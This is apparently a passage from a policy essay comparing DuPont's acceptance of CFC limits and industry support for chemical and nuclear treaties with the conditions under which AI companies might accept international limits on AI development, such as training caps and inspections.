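The discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985 revived pressure for regulation. The next year, DuPont's scientists concluded that growing CFC production would damage the ozone layer in almost every case they modeled, and the company's managers expected a strict American law. In September 1986, DuPont announced that it supported a worldwide limit on CFC emissions, though it still saw no immediate danger at current levels. It said substitutes could be available in volume in roughly five years if the market or the government provided an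 incentive.

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that a global limit would also help DuPont's profits. The substitutes would sell for 5 to 10 times as much as the two main CFCs, and fewer companies had the skill to make them. Most customers could afford the difference because refrigerant was a small part of the final product's cost. For example, if the refrigerant in a $600 refrigerator cost $3, a tenfold increase would raise the total price by $27, or less than 5 percent. A treaty would also bind the European companies that had gained from the American ban on sprays. DuPont's support depended partly on assurances that the treaty would give those companies no new advantage.

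The Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve CFC production by the end of the century and restricted CFC trade with countries that did not join. DuPont would have preferred a slower transition, but it preferred the treaty to the stricter American law it expected otherwise.

DuPont always said that it had followed the science, and the events of March 1988 partly support this. Early that month, its chairman was still telling senators that the evidence did "not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", as quoted in *Du Pont*, Greenpeace's hostile history of the company. Then an international panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the Northern Hemisphere. Less than a week later, DuPont decided to give up CFCs altogether. Glas, in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, set the turn of the century as the date. New evidence seems to have determined when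 DuPont acted, but the company could act so fast because it had already decided in 1986 that its future lay in substitutes.

After the treaty, DuPont's research spending rose to more than $30 million in 1988 and $45 million in 1989. Competing producers also jointly tested the safety of new chemicals. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and the United States later moved its own deadline up to the end of 1995.

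DuPont did not get everything it had hoped for. Electronics companies learned to clean circuit boards with water, or to avoid cleaning them, and so stopped buying the most profitable of DuPont's remaining CFCs. Congress taxed the extra profits that producers made as CFCs became scarce. It also limited HCFCs, substitutes that damage the ozone layer less than CFCs do and that DuPont had argued were essential. In 1991 DuPont urged the government to end CFCs sooner, while resisting some of the restrictions on its new products.

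### What made the limits acceptable

| Industry | What the treaty restricted | Treatment of competitors | Company secrets | Cost of staying outside | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Weapons; companies had to report and admit inspectors | Same rules in all member countries | Site agreements and managed access | Lost exports | Main trade group supported the treaty |
| Drugs | Weapons; companies would have had to admit visitors | Most visits expected in a few advanced countries | US government judged the protections too weak | None, because the US could block the protocol | US rejected the protocol |
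| Nuclear power | Weapons; companies had to admit inspectors | Nuclear-armed states exempt, but US and Britain offered inspections | Inspections focused on strategic points | Safeguards on imported material anyway | West Germany ratified after winning limits |
| CFCs | The product itself | Cuts for American and European producers | Little need for plant inspections | Restrictions on CFC trade | DuPont supported limits, then a phaseout |

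The best explanation for why chemical and nuclear companies accepted their treaties is that doing so cost them little, since neither industry had to give up a product it wanted to sell to civilians. CFC makers had to give one up, but the larger ones expected to earn more from its replacement. A company can therefore accept even a ban on its product if it has a good substitute to sell and the ban makes customers switch to that substitute.

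Equal treatment mattered in all three successful cases. West German companies wanted American plants inspected too, and DuPont wanted its European competitors to face the same cuts. Protecting secrets mattered wherever foreigners would enter a plant. It mattered less for CFCs, because governments could check compliance mostly from production and trade figures.

Another condition, seen in DuPont's case, is the threat of a stricter domestic law. Companies compare a treaty with what they expect to happen without it. A company that expects no regulation has much less reason to support a treaty than one that expects Congress to act alone.

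Four cases are too few to show which conditions are necessary. The failed protocol lacked several of them, and the government's objections might have defeated it even if it had satisfied the companies.

### How well the conditions fit AI

A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would resemble the Chemical Weapons Convention. AI companies earn little or nothing from such uses and already try to prevent them, so most would probably accept the ban if inspections were tolerable. But a cap on training would restrict the next version of their main product, so chemical makers' support for the convention in 1997 is no reason to expect AI companies to support a cap.

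Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight points and finds AI harder to control on most of them. He gives the most weight to the difficulty of separating military from civilian AI, the problem Vaynman and Volpe raise. He also notes that developing chemical or biological weapons brings disgrace, while leading in AI brings prestige, and that armies can usually replace chemical weapons with conventional ones but have no substitute for AI. The ratings are his own judgments and describe the incentives of governments more than those of companies, though the lack of a substitute is a problem for companies too.

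CFCs are the closest of the four cases to AI, but they brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's sales. Anthropic and OpenAI earn nearly everything from AI models, so a badly designed limit could ruin them. Google and Microsoft are more like DuPont because they have large profits from other products. Those profits would help them survive a limit but don't give them a reason to want one. Meta, for example, earns almost all its money from advertising and has been the clearest opponent of a slowdown.

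A substitute could play the same role in AI only if it did the customer's work with less danger. If a law allowed companies to sell more capable models only after proving them safe, the companies best at safety research would face fewer competitors and could charge more. This would give them a motive much like DuPont's.

By 1980, DuPont had identified several chemicals that might replace CFCs and could estimate how long they would take to develop. AI companies have no comparable list of methods for making very capable models safe, and they cannot reliably predict when such methods will be ready. But DuPont did not have a finished product in 1986 either, and it had neglected the research for years because no law gave customers a reason to buy a substitute. Waiting for a substitute before imposing a limit can therefore delay the substitute. Acting first is riskier in AI because nobody can be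 sure that the research will succeed.

Equal treatment should be easier to arrange among AI companies than among thousands of chemical plants, because only a small number of companies train the most capable AI models. CFC production was similarly concentrated, with fewer than half a dozen large producers dominating it. Suspicion could still be a problem. When DuPont called for limits on CFCs in 1986, European producers feared that it had secretly made a breakthrough in substitutes. Anthropic's competitors may be just as wary of its calls for slower progress. An agreement would also have to treat American and Chinese companies alike in practice, which would require each country to trust inspections in the other.

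Those inspections would put more at risk than the chemical ones did. A visitor to a chemical plant might learn part of a process, but someone who copied a model's weights could run the whole product. Inspectors who only check how much computing power a company used may not need access to the weights. The chemical industry's trial inspections are a good precedent for Daley's proposal to test methods with companies in advance. Chesterman notes that international organizations are often badly suited to direct participation by companies, and sometimes strongly opposed to it. The chemical makers worked through the American government instead, and AI companies could do the same.

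Members of an AI treaty could put strong pressure on most countries to join by refusing to sell advanced chips to non-members, much as the chemical treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals. But this would put little pressure on the United States or China, which together have most of the world's AI computing power. American chemical companies feared exclusion in 1997 because the treaty was going ahead without them. An AI treaty would be of little use without the United States or China, so either could stop it by refusing to join, as the United States stopped the biological weapons protocol.

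If AI companies did accept a limit, they would probably keep fighting over its details. Falkner describes how the British company ICI moved faster than DuPont from HCFCs to HFCs, which do not harm the ozone layer. European governments then began calling for tighter limits on HCFCs, while DuPont and its allies warned against hasty cuts. An AI company whose models needed less computing power to train might similarly support a lower cap than its competitors could accept.
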